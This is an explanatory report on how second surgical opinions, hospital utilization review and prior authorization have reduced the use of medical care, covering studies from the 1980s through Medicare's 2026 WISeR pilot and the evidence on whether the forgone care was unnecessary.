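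The American College of Surgeons was harsher. Its director wrote to the secretary of Health and Human Services in 1983 that the professional literature had "completely discredited" the subcommittee's extrapolations, and that nobody had defined unnecessary surgery satisfactorily. The College represented surgeons, whose work was under suspicion, but Pauly, who did not, had reached much the same view of the arithmetic. Neither showed that unnecessary surgery was rare, and Pauly concluded that nobody knew whether it was common or rare. Senator Heinz still used the estimate when he opened the 1985 hearing, citing about 2 million unnecessary operations.

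### The same facts, different advice

In a real program, a consultant may disagree because they have better information, such as the result of a repeated test. Rutkow, Gittelsohn and Zuidema (1979) removed that source of disagreement by giving surgeons the same written cases for seven operations, so any differences in their advice came from how they judged the facts. However, a surgeon reading a written case cannot examine the patient or ask what the patient wants. Zuidema had already told the House subcommittee that "unnecessary" was very hard to define, especially when experts differ.

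In a more recent survey, *Surgical management of complex ileocolonic Crohn's disease*, 12 assessors watched videos of the small bowel in eight cases of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. They agreed 87.7 percent of the time on whether to remove the diseased section where the small bowel meets the colon, but only 57.4 percent of the time on whether the patient needed further procedures, such as widening a narrowed stretch of bowel. Kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.82 for removing the diseased section and 0.36 for the further procedures.

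The survey's title describes its subjects as colorectal surgeons who treat inflammatory bowel disease, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their disagreement. High agreement would not prove the surgeons right, because it measures only whether their answers are consistent.

Surgeons may also agree on the medical facts but disagree about what matters. Pauly used British research from the 1960s to compare the costs and benefits of removing a child's tonsils and adenoids. Over five years, the operation saved a child about 22 days of illness, net of recovery time, and 4.3 visits to the doctor. Pauly valued a day of illness at $25, roughly what parents might pay a babysitter, and a visit at $30, including travel and waiting. The benefits came to $679. The costs of the hospital, the doctors and a small risk of death came to between $410 and $450, so the operation was worth having.

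If parents instead value avoiding a day of a child's illness at $10, the benefits are $349 and the operation is unnecessary, even though its medical results are the same. A surgeon who recommends it and a consultant who does not may both have read the research correctly but made different guesses about what the parents value. Pauly pointed out that doctors have no special expertise in those values, and this applies to the consultant as much as to the surgeon.

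Pauly cited Alain Enthoven's suggestion that when two doctors disagree about an operation, its benefit may be small. If so, a second opinion against surgery would be a sign that the decision is close and that the patient's own preferences ought to count for more. This is useful for the patient to know, but it doesn't show how many operations are unnecessary. Second opinions also fail to identify a useless operation when both doctors mistakenly believe it helps.

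### What would give a better standard

Surgeons could improve these reviews by agreeing in advance, in writing, on when an operation is justified. Reviewers could then apply those criteria instead of relying only on their own habits, and other people could check their work. *Are recommended spine operations either unnecessary or too complex?* (2013) cites two counts of unnecessary recommendations for spine surgery. Epstein and Hood reported in 2011 that surgeons had recommended unnecessary operations to 17.2 percent of 274 patients. Gamache reported in 2012 that the same was true of 44.5 percent of 155 patients. All of Gamache's patients had come for a second opinion, while some of Epstein and Hood's had come for a first, so differences between the patients may explain the gap as much as differences between the reviewers.

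Epstein and Hood did state a criterion. They called an operation unnecessary if the surgeon had recommended it for pain alone, in a patient with no neurological deficit (such as weakness or numbness) and no significant abnormality on a scan. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of such research, describes a later study in which Epstein put operations that were too extensive, or that approached the spine from the wrong side, in a separate category. A reader can at least argue with these rules, and someone in severe pain might well want to, since whether pain alone can justify an operation depends partly on what the patient is willing to risk.

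The choice of criteria can matter more than the choice of reviewer. In 1982 the Senate Special Committee on Aging heard evidence that 30 to 50 percent of heart pacemaker implants were unnecessary. Medicare then issued revised guidelines and had its review organizations check every proposed implant. From July 1984 they denied 333 of 22,428, or 1.5 percent. Some of the cardiologists who had drawn up stricter guidelines believed that up to a third of implants were still unnecessary. If a third of the reviewed implants were unnecessary, the reviewers caught fewer than one in twenty of them. If Medicare's guidelines were right, reviewers using the stricter ones would have denied many necessary implants. The number of denials doesn't show which guidelines were better, because reviewers could apply either set correctly. Written criteria make reviewers more consistent, but the criteria themselves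 can be wrong.

To find out whether the criteria are right, somebody has to follow the patients. Thomas Graboys did this for the 100 heart patients who had come to his group for second opinions. Of the 76 who stayed on medical treatment, one had died after an average of about 18 months. Of the 24 who had surgery, two had died, one in a car accident, and results for 11 were not yet available. Graboys's team had also followed an earlier group of 142 patients for five years without surgery, and their death rate from coronary disease was less than 1 percent.

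These results are better evidence than a third cardiologist's opinion would have been, because they bear on whether patients would soon die without surgery, the fear that drove many toward it. They do not show how the same patients would have done with the operation. Graboys's patients had stable symptoms and good heart muscle, and those who chose surgery may have differed from those who did not. A trial that randomly assigned similar patients to surgery or other treatment would deal with that problem. It would also need to record pain and the ability to work, since patients also have surgery to improve these.

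Follow-up can mislead evaluators if they judge a decision by what the surgeon learned only later. Pauly gives the example of hospital committees examining the tissue a surgeon has removed. Healthy tissue does not prove that the operation was a mistake, because an informed patient might reasonably have accepted surgery rather than risk leaving a dangerous condition untreated. Likewise, if a consultant advises against surgery and the patient later becomes ill, that one case does not show that the advice was bad. Evaluators have to compare results across many similar patients.

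The government's study of the Massachusetts program came closer to this. Its draft report found that the program had "no appreciable impact on health outcomes" among uncomplicated cases. This offers some reassurance about false rejections, since keeping many patients from operations they badly needed should have left them in worse health. But the result would be the same if consultants changed too few decisions to have a visible effect on health.

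Pauly thought that comparing patients who see a consultant with similar patients who do not could also help to measure unnecessary surgery. If the consultants explained the patient's condition and the likely results of surgery, their patients would be closer to his imaginary informed patient. The difference between the two groups' surgery rates would then give some indication of how many operations people accept only because they know too little.

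## How utilization review works and what it did to hospital use

The utilization review that spread through American health plans in the 1980s mostly checked whether patients needed a hospital bed, and for how many nights, while second surgical opinions checked whether they needed an operation. The Institute of Medicine's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1989) reports that by the end of the decade review firms were also starting to question the need for particular procedures, from heart bypass surgery to bunion removal.

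### From the first call to an appeal

*Utilization Review* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the routine in detail. GAO, which audited federal programs for Congress, sent a questionnaire to 294 organizations about their work in 1990, and 79 that reviewed medical and surgical cases completed it. GAO did not verify their answers.

For an elective admission, review began when the patient, the doctor or someone in the doctor's office telephoned the review firm and described the proposed care and the patient's medical history. In an emergency, the patient went straight into the hospital, and the plan might require a review within one to three days. A patient who never got approval might have to pay a larger share of the bill.

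A registered nurse usually handled the first review, comparing the case with written criteria that set out what would justify a hospital stay for a given diagnosis or level of care. Most firms got these criteria from commercial developers. If the nurse found that the patient's symptoms, diagnosis or planned procedure called for services that only a hospital could provide, she or he could approve the request without asking anyone else. The Institute of Medicine objected that the criteria were sometimes vague or even secret, so a surgeon might not know which facts the nurse was looking for.

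If the case did not fit the criteria, the nurse could pass it to a second reviewer, usually a physician. In 1990, the industry's accreditation body published standards that required a physician to review any case the first reviewer did not recommend. GAO found that the average review firm had about 85 physician advisers or consultants but only four full-time physicians. The physicians had much less training in the written criteria than the nurses did, but they could add medical judgment about patients who did not fit those criteria.

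Reviewers preferred bargaining to refusing. They might suggest a shorter hospital stay or an outpatient operation. The treating doctor could agree, as Greta Harrison's surgeon did, or supply facts that changed the reviewer's mind.

The review firm then made a recommendation to the insurer, which often followed it when deciding whether to pay. Even after an approval, the insurer could refuse the claim if the information behind the approval turned out to be seriously wrong or if the patient's plan did not cover the service. The Institute of Medicine thought such reversals were rare.

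Review continued after the patient entered the hospital. In concurrent review, the firm checked whether the patient still needed to be there and decided whether to authorize more days. About half of the firms that did this reported their results to GAO, and those firms granted 62 percent of requests for a longer stay without changes.

A patient or doctor could usually appeal a refusal by contacting the firm, discussing the case again and adding information. If the first appeal failed, a second might follow. Appeals took from hours to weeks, though some firms had a faster procedure for emergencies. At 16 firms, the person who had issued the refusal was also the first to review the appeal.

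### Few refusals, many shorter stays

Reviewers formally refused very few requests, perhaps 1 to 2 percent of cases according to the Institute of Medicine's *Executive Summary* (1989), and they reversed some of those refusals on appeal. GAO asked firms about the outcomes of their 1990 preadmission reviews, and the table shows the averages per firm.

| Reviewer's answer | Reviews | Appeals | Successful appeals |
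|---|---|---|---|
| Approved as requested | 13,103 | n/a | n/a |
| Approved a shorter stay | 9,835 | 258 | 157 |
| Moved the patient to outpatient care or another setting | 657 | 13 | 13 |
| Recommended refusal because the medical need was unproven | 860 | 107 | 39 |

The number of firms reporting varies from figure to figure, so the table can't be used to calculate an exact refusal rate. A few very large firms also raise the averages. Firms carried out a mean of about 37,600 reviews before admission, but the median was below 9,900. Even so, reviewers shortened far more stays than they refused, so counting only refusals would miss most of what they did.

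It is harder to tell how many of the refusals were wrong. An appeal can succeed because the reviewer misjudged the case, or because the doctor added a fact missing from the first call. Patients who never appealed may also have had good cases. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) cites a study by Imperiale and colleagues that followed patients after a Medicare review organization declined to certify their admission and found no evidence of appreciable harm. But in an American Medical Association survey, almost a third of the doctors who replied believed that a delayed or refused approval had made a patient's illness or injury worse. Only 30 percent of the doctors surveyed replied, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to do so.

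Reviewers also missed some inappropriate care. GAO (1989) found that Medicare's review organizations typically identified a lower rate of it than independent contractors or researchers did.

### From Medicare to private employers

Those organizations were Medicare's third attempt at reviewing hospital use. When Congress created the program in 1965, it required hospitals to run their own review committees, which a 1970 Senate document called "more form than substance." In 1972 Congress authorized professional standards review organizations (PSROs), local bodies controlled by doctors. According to *Private Utilization Review*, a law article, they were fully operating in most states by the end of the 1970s. PSROs reviewed care before or during treatment, but the Institute of Medicine reports that most of them delegated the work to hospitals and that they had little power to penalize doctors.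 Gabel and Monheit, in *Will Competition Plans Change Insurer Provider Relationships*, note that even the most favorable evaluation found that the program barely paid for itself. In 1982 Congress replaced PSROs with statewide peer review organizations (PROs), which mostly reviewed care after patients had received it. A PRO that judged a stay unnecessary therefore had to deny payment for care already given while staying on good terms with the doctors who gave it. That may be one reason PROs found less inappropriate care than outside researchers did.

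Private payers mostly reviewed care in advance. The first to require review tended to be powerful in their local markets. They included Caterpillar, a manufacturer with large plants in smaller cities, and the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans in Pennsylvania. Other employers followed quickly, and by 1988 nearly all large firms required prior approval for hospital admissions. The Institute of Medicine estimated that the share of employees in such programs rose from 5 percent in 1984 to between 50 and 75 percent by the end of the decade.

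### Before and after

The companies that sold review claimed large effects. One showed the Institute of Medicine committee figures for three clients, and in each case hospital days fell by about a third within two years. Annual days per 1,000 people covered fell from 579 to 389 at a food and chemical company, from 627 to 416 at an aerospace company, and from 1,065 to 703 at a consumer products company. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina reported that a pilot program had helped cut hospital days by 37 percent.

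Figures like these are weak evidence that review reduced hospital use, because use was falling anyway. Among people under 65, it began to level off and then drop in the late 1970s, before most employers had review, and it dropped faster in the 1980s. Surgeons were performing more operations safely outside the hospital, and employers that introduced review often made workers pay more of their own bills as well. Deere & Company, a manufacturer, hired PSROs in 1977 to review its employees' care and saw hospital days fall by 21 percent over 36 months. But Deere's staff also visited hospitals to discuss how much care they were providing, and in 1980 the company began to offer health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which provide care for a fixed payment per member.

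Chance can also make review look effective. An employer is more likely to buy review after a year of unusually high hospital use. If some of that use was bad luck, use will probably fall the next year with or without review. A company that sells review also has an incentive to showcase the clients whose hospital use fell most.

### Groups with and without review

A comparison group helps separate the effect of review from the general decline in hospital use. In 1984 Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts added a version of its traditional plan that included review. The traditional plan had used 680 hospital days per 1,000 members in 1983. By 1985, members with review used 520 days, 24 percent fewer, while members without review used 600, 12 percent fewer. A decline half as large therefore occurred without review. The remaining difference may still overstate the program's effect, because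 subscribers who chose the new option may have differed from those who did not.

In 1985 the electronics company RCA tried the same comparison within its own workforce, putting about half of its employees, early retirees and their dependents under a set of review programs. Hospital use fell in both groups, but more in the reviewed group. Days in the hospital for surgery unexpectedly rose in both, but less in the reviewed group. In Michigan, an evaluation for the state and the Service Employees International Union found that in the first year hospital use fell more under review than in a statewide comparison group, but in the second year it did not.

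The result can also change depending on which hospitals are counted. Blue Cross of Greater Philadelphia introduced review through its 1985 contract with local hospitals. Between 1984 and 1986, inpatient days fell by 23 percent at the contracting hospitals and rose by 28 percent at the others. Most of the others specialized in care such as mental health and rehabilitation, so the increase cannot simply be patients whom reviewers had kept out of ordinary hospitals. Still, counting only the contracting hospitals would have overstated the overall fall in hospital use.

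### What the claims studies found

Feldstein, Wickizer and Wheeler (1988) had better data. They used one insurer's claims to compare employee groups with and without review, and also followed groups over time. They adjusted for some differences in employees, patients' illnesses, local medical markets and benefits. The Institute of Medicine, drawing on this study and a related one by Wickizer and colleagues (1989), reports that review reduced admissions by 13 percent, hospital days by 11 percent and total medical spending by 6 percent between 1984 and 1986. Wickizer (1992) analyzed 223 insured groups and found about 12 percent fewer admissions with review.

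These estimates are much smaller than the companies' own figures and much more credible. They still depend on the adjustments, because employers chose whether to have review, and those that chose it may have differed from the others in ways the claims did not record. Some groups also had review before the first year of data, so the researchers could not observe what happened when it began.

Groups that had used a lot of hospital care had significant decreases in use and cost after adopting utilization review, while groups with low earlier use did not. The heavy users may have had more unnecessary care to cut, or some of them may only have been returning to normal after a year of unusually high use.

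Aetna, a large insurer, compared 122,299 employees under its review program with 296,519 who were not, over a year and a half ending in December 1987. After the company's researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups, admissions had fallen by nearly 8 percent with review and by 1 percent without it. Hospital days had fallen by about 4 percent with review and 2 percent without it. Because admissions fell faster than days under review, the average stay got longer, which suggests that the admissions avoided were mostly short ones. Counting admissions therefore overstates how much hospital care review prevented. Feldstein's figures show the same pattern, though less strongly.

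Scheffler and colleagues (1988) got a more mixed result from Blue Cross claims for 1980 to 1986. Plans that reviewed admissions in advance had fewer admissions, but they did not pay less for inpatient care per 1,000 members. However, the researchers knew only whether a plan had a review program, not how many members it covered. They treated a program covering 1 percent of a plan's members the same as one covering 90 percent, which could easily hide a real effect.

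### A lower bill that kept growing

The Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 1989 that utilization review had reduced hospital use for some payers by more than other changes could explain. The effect on total costs was less clear, partly because patients got more care outside the hospital. The committee did not think review had changed the long-term growth of spending. Employers whose cost growth had slowed for a while were returning to the earlier trend.

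A one-time reduction is worth having, but an employer may not notice it for long. Suppose that a health plan's spending grows by 10 percent a year and that review cuts it by 6 percent. Spending returns to its old level in about eight months. If review keeps working, the plan still spends 6 percent less than it would have without review, but an employer who hoped that review would stop the growth would be disappointed, because spending still rises by 10 percent a year.

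The committee's judgment is reasonable, but it rests on imperfect studies. Many followed groups for only a year or two after review began, which is too short to show much about long-run growth. Many of the reports also came from people who wanted good results. Review companies had a product to sell, and benefits managers wanted to look effective to their superiors. Unions also had a reason to favor review, since the alternative might be a cut in benefits. The committee also complained that evaluators had not compared the parts of a program, such as review before admission and review during the stay, so an employer could not tell which part was working.

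### Real review and sham review

By the 1990s more than 90 percent of health insurance plans reviewed their members' care, so it was hard to find similar patients without review. In *Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan* (1995), Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues created a comparison group within a health plan in New York City. Half of the members had real review, and the other half had a sham review that approved every request.

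Review programs of the time tried to move surgery, psychiatric care and substance abuse treatment out of the hospital. They also encouraged patients to have tests before admission instead of spending extra days in a hospital bed, and to recover at home with nursing care. Sham review put no pressure on doctors to make these changes.

The members with real review had fewer diagnostic and surgical procedures, but the two halves otherwise used similar care. This seems at first to conflict with the claims studies, in which review reduced admissions by about an eighth.

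The two kinds of study measure different things. If doctors in both halves of the New York plan believed that reviewers would examine their requests, they had the same reason to hold back doubtful ones. Any such deterrence would have lowered the use of care equally in both halves, so the comparison measured only the effect of the reviewers' decisions, including the changes they negotiated.

Suppose doctors would admit 100 patients if nobody reviewed their decisions. Because they expect review, they request only 90 admissions, and reviewers turn down two, leaving 88. That is 12 percent fewer than in a plan with no review, but only about 2 percent fewer than in a plan with sham review, where doctors also request 90 admissions and reviewers approve them all.

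Deterrence would also explain how reviewers who refused 1 or 2 percent of requests could reduce admissions by 12 percent, although negotiation must account for some of the gap. But the difference between the two kinds of study does not measure deterrence. The results of the claims studies may still partly reflect differences between employers, and the New York study covered one plan, in a city where doctors may already have adapted to other insurers' reviewers. A direct test would need a third group of patients whose doctors knew that nobody would review their care.

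## How prior authorization reduces the use of care

Prior authorization today, unlike the hospital reviews of the 1980s, usually concerns a single service, such as a drug, a scan or an injection. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024), a study of Medicare drug coverage, cites a survey in which more than half of all prior authorization requests were for drugs.

Private insurers use prior authorization widely, including in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, hardly used it until recently. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1 percent of its spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, required approval in 2023. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare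 and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), a six-year pilot in six states. The pilot's published rules show how a request works.

### One request, from the list to the denial

Suppose a surgeon in Ohio wants to operate on the arthritic knee of a patient with traditional Medicare, rinsing out the joint and trimming the damaged tissue through small cuts.

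The surgeon's office first checks whether the knee operation is on the payer's list. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) lists it. CMS chose services that already had public coverage rules, that doctors usually schedule in advance, and that were common or expensive enough to matter. If a patient with the same knee problem were in a Medicare Advantage plan, that plan's list would apply instead.

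The office then fills in a form with codes for the diagnosis and the operation, and attaches the patient's records. For this operation, the records must show that the arthritis is early or fairly mild and that the patient has symptoms other than pain, such as a knee that catches or locks. Under Epstein and Hood's similar criterion for spine surgery, pain alone did not justify an operation. The knee rule was already a condition of Medicare payment, and the WISeR pilot moves the check to before the operation.

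The request goes to a technology company that CMS has hired to review cases in Ohio. CMS encourages these companies to use artificial intelligence, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. When CMS asked Medicare Advantage insurers about similar technology, some reported that approval was almost instant for services with very clear criteria. Under WISeR, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal before the company issues it.

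The company normally has three days to decide, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. Other payers may take longer. Undark (2026) reports that since January 2026 most public-sector health plans have had to make certain decisions within 72 hours if the request is urgent and seven days if it is not. Private insurers have promised to standardize electronic requests by 2027 and to require approval for fewer services.

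If the company approves the operation, the surgeon has 120 days to perform it. If the company refuses, it must explain which information was missing or which rule the case did not meet. The surgeon can then send a fuller request as many times as necessary, and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the condition. Many refusals may therefore have more to do with the paperwork than with the condition of the patient's knee.

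If prior authorization is still refused, the surgeon can operate anyway but must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. Medicare will then deny the claim, and the surgeon or the patient can appeal.

The surgeon can also skip the request, which CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that set up the pilot, describes as voluntary. But if the surgeon operates without submitting one, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the surgeon risks not being paid. CMS also planned to exempt doctors whose requests are nearly always approved, and suggested a threshold of 90 percent.

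### Refusing, giving up and switching

Prior authorization can reduce the use of a service in three ways. The payer can refuse a request, the doctor can decide that asking is too much work, or the doctor can choose a service that needs no approval.

Only refusals appear in a payer's count of denials, which omits the requests that doctors never made.

Requesting prior authorization takes work. In an American Medical Association survey that Brot and colleagues cite, 34 percent of doctors had at least one staff member who worked only on prior authorization. Doctors may also not ask because they expect a refusal. Patients often learn at the pharmacy that a drug needs approval, and someone then has to go back to the doctor. One industry survey found that 83 percent of drug requests started this way, after the doctor had written the prescription. Some patients probably never go back, so no request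 is made even though nobody decided against it.

The payer often wants the doctor to switch drugs. If two drugs work equally well and only the expensive one needs approval, switching to the cheaper one saves money without harming the patient. But if the cheaper drug works less well for a particular patient, that patient gets worse treatment.

The paperwork can also help the payer by discouraging requests for less valuable care. Economists use the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must accept to get a benefit, and Nichols and Zeckhauser explained in 1982 how an ordeal can screen applicants. For example, a doctor might have two patients who could take an expensive new drug, but time to fill in the form for only one. If one patient has already tried the cheaper drug and got no better, while the other has never tried it, the doctor will probably choose the first. The insurer then avoids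 paying for the less valuable prescription without needing to know which patient was which.

If the patient who needs the new drug has a doctor with no clerk, and the other patient's doctor has a clerk who handles such forms all day, the form screens out the patient who needs the drug. The result then depends on how easily each office can do paperwork, which may have nothing to do with the patient's condition. The doctor also does the work while the patient gets the benefit, so even a doctor with time to spare may give up too soon.

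Brot and colleagues put this in a simple model. Suppose an insured patient pays nothing for a drug, and the doctor values the patient's benefit as if it were the doctor's own. The doctor will then request the drug whenever its benefit over the next best option is at least as large as the burden of asking. The burden screens perfectly if it equals the drug's extra cost. If the drug costs $500 more than the alternative, a form that takes $20 of somebody's time is far too small a burden, because the doctor would still request the drug for a patient who gained only $50 of benefit. A much more time-consuming form would screen better, but every patient who needed the drug would have to go through it too.

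A prior authorization form is a nuisance, but it also conveys information. The payer can learn from it that the patient has tried the cheaper drug, and the doctor can learn what the payer regards as good value. Brot and colleagues therefore call it an "informative ordeal." They note that when people must clear hurdles themselves to get public benefits, research has tended to find that the hurdles keep out people who would benefit a lot. Research on review aimed at doctors has been more encouraging. In a study of physical therapy by Gandhi and Shi, most of the benefit came from the monitoring rather than the burden. This is a reason to prefer forms that have good questions and take little time to complete.

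### What happened when chance assigned the restrictions

In the claims studies of hospital review, employers had chosen whether to use it. Brot and colleagues studied a setting where chance heavily influenced which patients faced prior authorization.

Private insurers provide Medicare's drug coverage, known as Part D, under contract with the government. About 30 percent of Medicare beneficiaries get a subsidy for this coverage because they have low incomes, and those with the full subsidy pay almost nothing for covered drugs. If they do not choose a plan, Medicare generally assigns them at random to one whose premium the subsidy covers. Brot and colleagues studied people whom Medicare had reassigned between 2007 and 2015 because their old plan had closed or the subsidy no longer covered its premium.

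The plans had very different restrictions. Of the nine plans available to these patients in New York in 2009, four covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor without restriction, two required prior authorization for it, and three did not cover it. Whether a patient there had unrestricted coverage for Lipitor therefore depended partly on luck.

The researchers compared use of the same drug, in the same region and year, between people assigned to plans that restricted it and people assigned to plans that did not. Their definition of prior authorization included rules that make patients try a cheaper drug first. About 91 percent of people were in their assigned plan. The researchers grouped everyone by assigned plan, including those who had switched, so that switching would not bias the result. Insurers still chose which drugs to restrict, so the estimates would be too large if plans also discouraged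 those drugs in other ways. However, the estimates changed little when the researchers allowed for other differences between plans.

Prior authorization reduced the share of people who took a drug by 26.9 percent, the days' supply by 33.8 percent, and spending on the drug by 21.9 percent.

Refusals probably explain only a small part of this reduction. Brot and colleagues had no data on requests, so they assumed from earlier studies that payers refused 4 percent of them. Of every 100 people who would have taken a drug without the restriction, about 73 took it with the restriction. At a 4 percent refusal rate, those 73 came from about 76 requests, so payers would have refused about 3 people, and the other 24 would have gone without the drug because nobody requested it. At 15 percent, the highest rate the researchers considered, refusals would account for about 13 of the 27 people who went without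 it. This arithmetic allows only one request per person, but it shows why a high approval rate is poor evidence that prior authorization has little effect.

About half of the lost use moved to another drug of the same type, and the rest was not replaced by any drug of that type. Because the replacements were much cheaper, they cost only 13.5 percent of what payers saved on the restricted drugs.

Patients who get no replacement drug are the main worry, and the evidence about them is mixed. Use fell by a smaller percentage among people already taking the drug, and for types of drug that the researchers expected to be especially beneficial, such as those for diabetes, depression and heart disease. Among people with five or more chronic conditions, another drug replaced 79 percent of the lost use, compared with 38 percent among people with none. These results suggest doctors made more effort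 when more was at stake. But use fell by a larger percentage among older and non-white patients, which is harder to explain by need.

The researchers also used ratings from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges whether drugs are worth their cost. Use fell slightly more for drugs the institute recommended than for those it did not. Good screening would have the opposite effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

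### Savings, paperwork and what patients lost

Brot and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if no plan had used prior authorization. They estimated that the restrictions saved $96 per person per year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending. Spending on restricted drugs was $112 lower, and spending on other drugs was about $16 higher.

The paperwork cost about $10 per person per year, assuming each request costs the doctor's office $18.53 and the insurer $3.95, based on an industry survey. The savings are much larger than the administrative cost under any realistic assumption. They would roughly cover the paperwork even if each request cost $200 and payers refused 15 percent of requests.

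This holds for the drugs that insurers chose to restrict, which were mostly expensive and had few users. When the researchers simulated prior authorization for every other covered drug, the additional paperwork cost more than it saved. Many more people take those drugs, and doctors would have to fill in a form for each patient to deter a few. About 91 percent of the people deterred would have taken nothing instead.

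The $86 left after paperwork is a net gain only if patients lost less than $86 worth of benefit. To estimate that loss, the researchers looked at people who had just joined the low-income program, which made their drugs almost free. The change in what these people took suggested how much patients would pay for the drugs. If the patients who gave up were the ones who valued the drugs least, they lost $56 of benefit per person per year, and prior authorization produced a net gain of about $31. If they were a random selection, they lost $207, for a net loss of about $120.

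So the same fall in use can be good or bad, depending on who gives up. Other versions of the calculation gave smaller losses, and in one, even random screening produced a net gain, though that estimate was very imprecise. Willingness to pay is also a doubtful measure of medical benefit, since patients sometimes skip drugs that would help them a lot. The researchers also looked directly for effects on health, but their results were compatible with either serious harm or significant improvement.

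In the same data, prior authorization reduced use by about as much as charging patients $441 more per prescription would have. The paperwork for a request cost about $22. Doctors would have given up much less often if they had weighed only that cost against the drug's value to the patient. Possible reasons for the difference are that doctors expected refusals, their offices were overworked, and some patients never returned to the doctor after going to the pharmacy.

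### WISeR in six states

WISeR is a more recent test that covers procedures instead of drugs. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and a different company reviews requests in each state. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. The procedures under review include the knee operation, epidural steroid injections for back pain, fusion of the neck bones, several implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal.

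Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the effects of Medicare's prior-authorization pilot in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used electronic health records to count the listed services that traditional Medicare patients received each month. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the two years before the pilot began and its first six months.

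The table combines their estimates with the study's unadjusted changes, as the physician Levin-Scherz (2026) reported them in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

| Services | Unadjusted change, pilot states | Unadjusted change, other states | Estimated effect, six months | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −15% | −21% | −9% |
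| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | About −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% | No significant change | n/a | n/a |

Prior authorization affected injections mostly by preventing an increase. Doctors in the pilot states gave somewhat fewer injections than before, while doctors elsewhere gave considerably more. A before-and-after comparison within the pilot states alone would have missed most of the effect on injections. It would have slightly overstated the effect on the other services, because their use was also falling elsewhere.

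The services in the table's last row, deep brain stimulation and a procedure that relieves pressure in the lower spine, are a check on the method. CMS had planned to include both but postponed them. If something else had reduced treatment in the six states, such as a shortage of specialists, use of these services should have declined too. Neprash and Barnett found no significant change, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the decline in the other services. The unadjusted figures still differ by 7 percentage points in the same direction, so a small part of the measured effect could have another cause.

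Use dropped as soon as the pilot began. The timing matters partly because CMS favored states that spent a lot on the listed services. Unusually high spending often falls back without any intervention, but such a fall would probably be gradual.

The effect on injections fell by more than half in the second quarter, while the effect on the other services barely changed. Neprash and Barnett suggest that the new process may have taken time to run smoothly, that doctors may have learned to meet the requirements, or both. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about administrative problems, including backlogs and questionable denials. Some patients may also have had their injection in the spring instead of the winter, in which case the first quarter's figure includes care that was delayed,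 not prevented.

A count of services cannot show whether use fell because the company refused requests, because doctors never sent them, or because patients had physical therapy instead. In the drug study, the researchers could at least see what patients took as a replacement.

Neprash said that the study cannot yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary." Some of it was probably wasteful, because CMS put these services on the list on the suspicion that many were. But that doesn't show that the patients who went without them were the ones who didn't need them. If doctors gave up on the cases with the most complicated records, some of the patients who needed treatment most may have gone without it.

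CMS points to an earlier program that required approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides. An evaluation of that program found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths that would suggest harm to patients. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to injections. A patient who loses an ambulance ride may still be able to reach the appointment by car, while one who loses an injection may stay in pain, which counts of hospital stays and deaths would not show.

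## How doctors change their behavior when they are reviewed

A surgeon who knows that a second surgeon will examine the patient may decide not to recommend a doubtful operation. This is called the sentinel effect. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought it explained why mandatory second opinion programs had worked and voluntary ones had not. If only 2 in 100 patients ask for a second opinion, a surgeon has little reason to consider what a second surgeon would say.

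The effect of review on surgeons is hard to measure because nobody records the operations they considered but did not propose. An evaluator can only look for a fall in the total number of operations and then work out how much of it has some other cause.

### Separating deterrence from advice

A mandatory program can reduce surgery in two ways. Surgeons may recommend fewer operations, and some patients may decline an operation after a consultant advises against it. Let d be the share of recommendations that surgeons no longer make, n the nonconfirmation rate, and f the share of nonconfirmed patients who forgo surgery. Then:

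total fall in surgery = d + (1 − d)nf

Suppose surgeons would have recommended 1,000 operations without the program. With d = 5%, they recommend 950. With n = 16%, consultants oppose 152 of those, and with f = 70%, about 106 of those 152 patients go without surgery. Operations fall by 50 + 106 = 156, or 15.6 percent, and the consultants' advice accounts for about two-thirds of the drop.

In practice, evaluators may know n, f and the total fall, and have to work out d:

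d = (total fall − nf) / (1 − nf)

Calculated this way, d includes every cause of the fall except the consultants' advice. It will be too high if surgery was already becoming less common, or if patients gave up on an operation to avoid another appointment.

McCarthy told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that surgical claims fell by 10 to 18 percent after companies and union funds introduced second opinions, a fall he called the sentinel effect. He also said that consultants did not confirm 14 to 18 percent of recommendations for surgery, and that two-thirds to almost 80 percent of those patients then went without it. But these figures imply that consultants' advice alone would reduce surgery by 9 to 14 percent. The table shows how much of the fall is left for deterrence to explain.

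| Total fall in surgery | Fall from consultants' advice (nf) | Implied deterrence (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 14.4% | Less than zero |
| 18% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| 18% | 14.4% | 4.2% |

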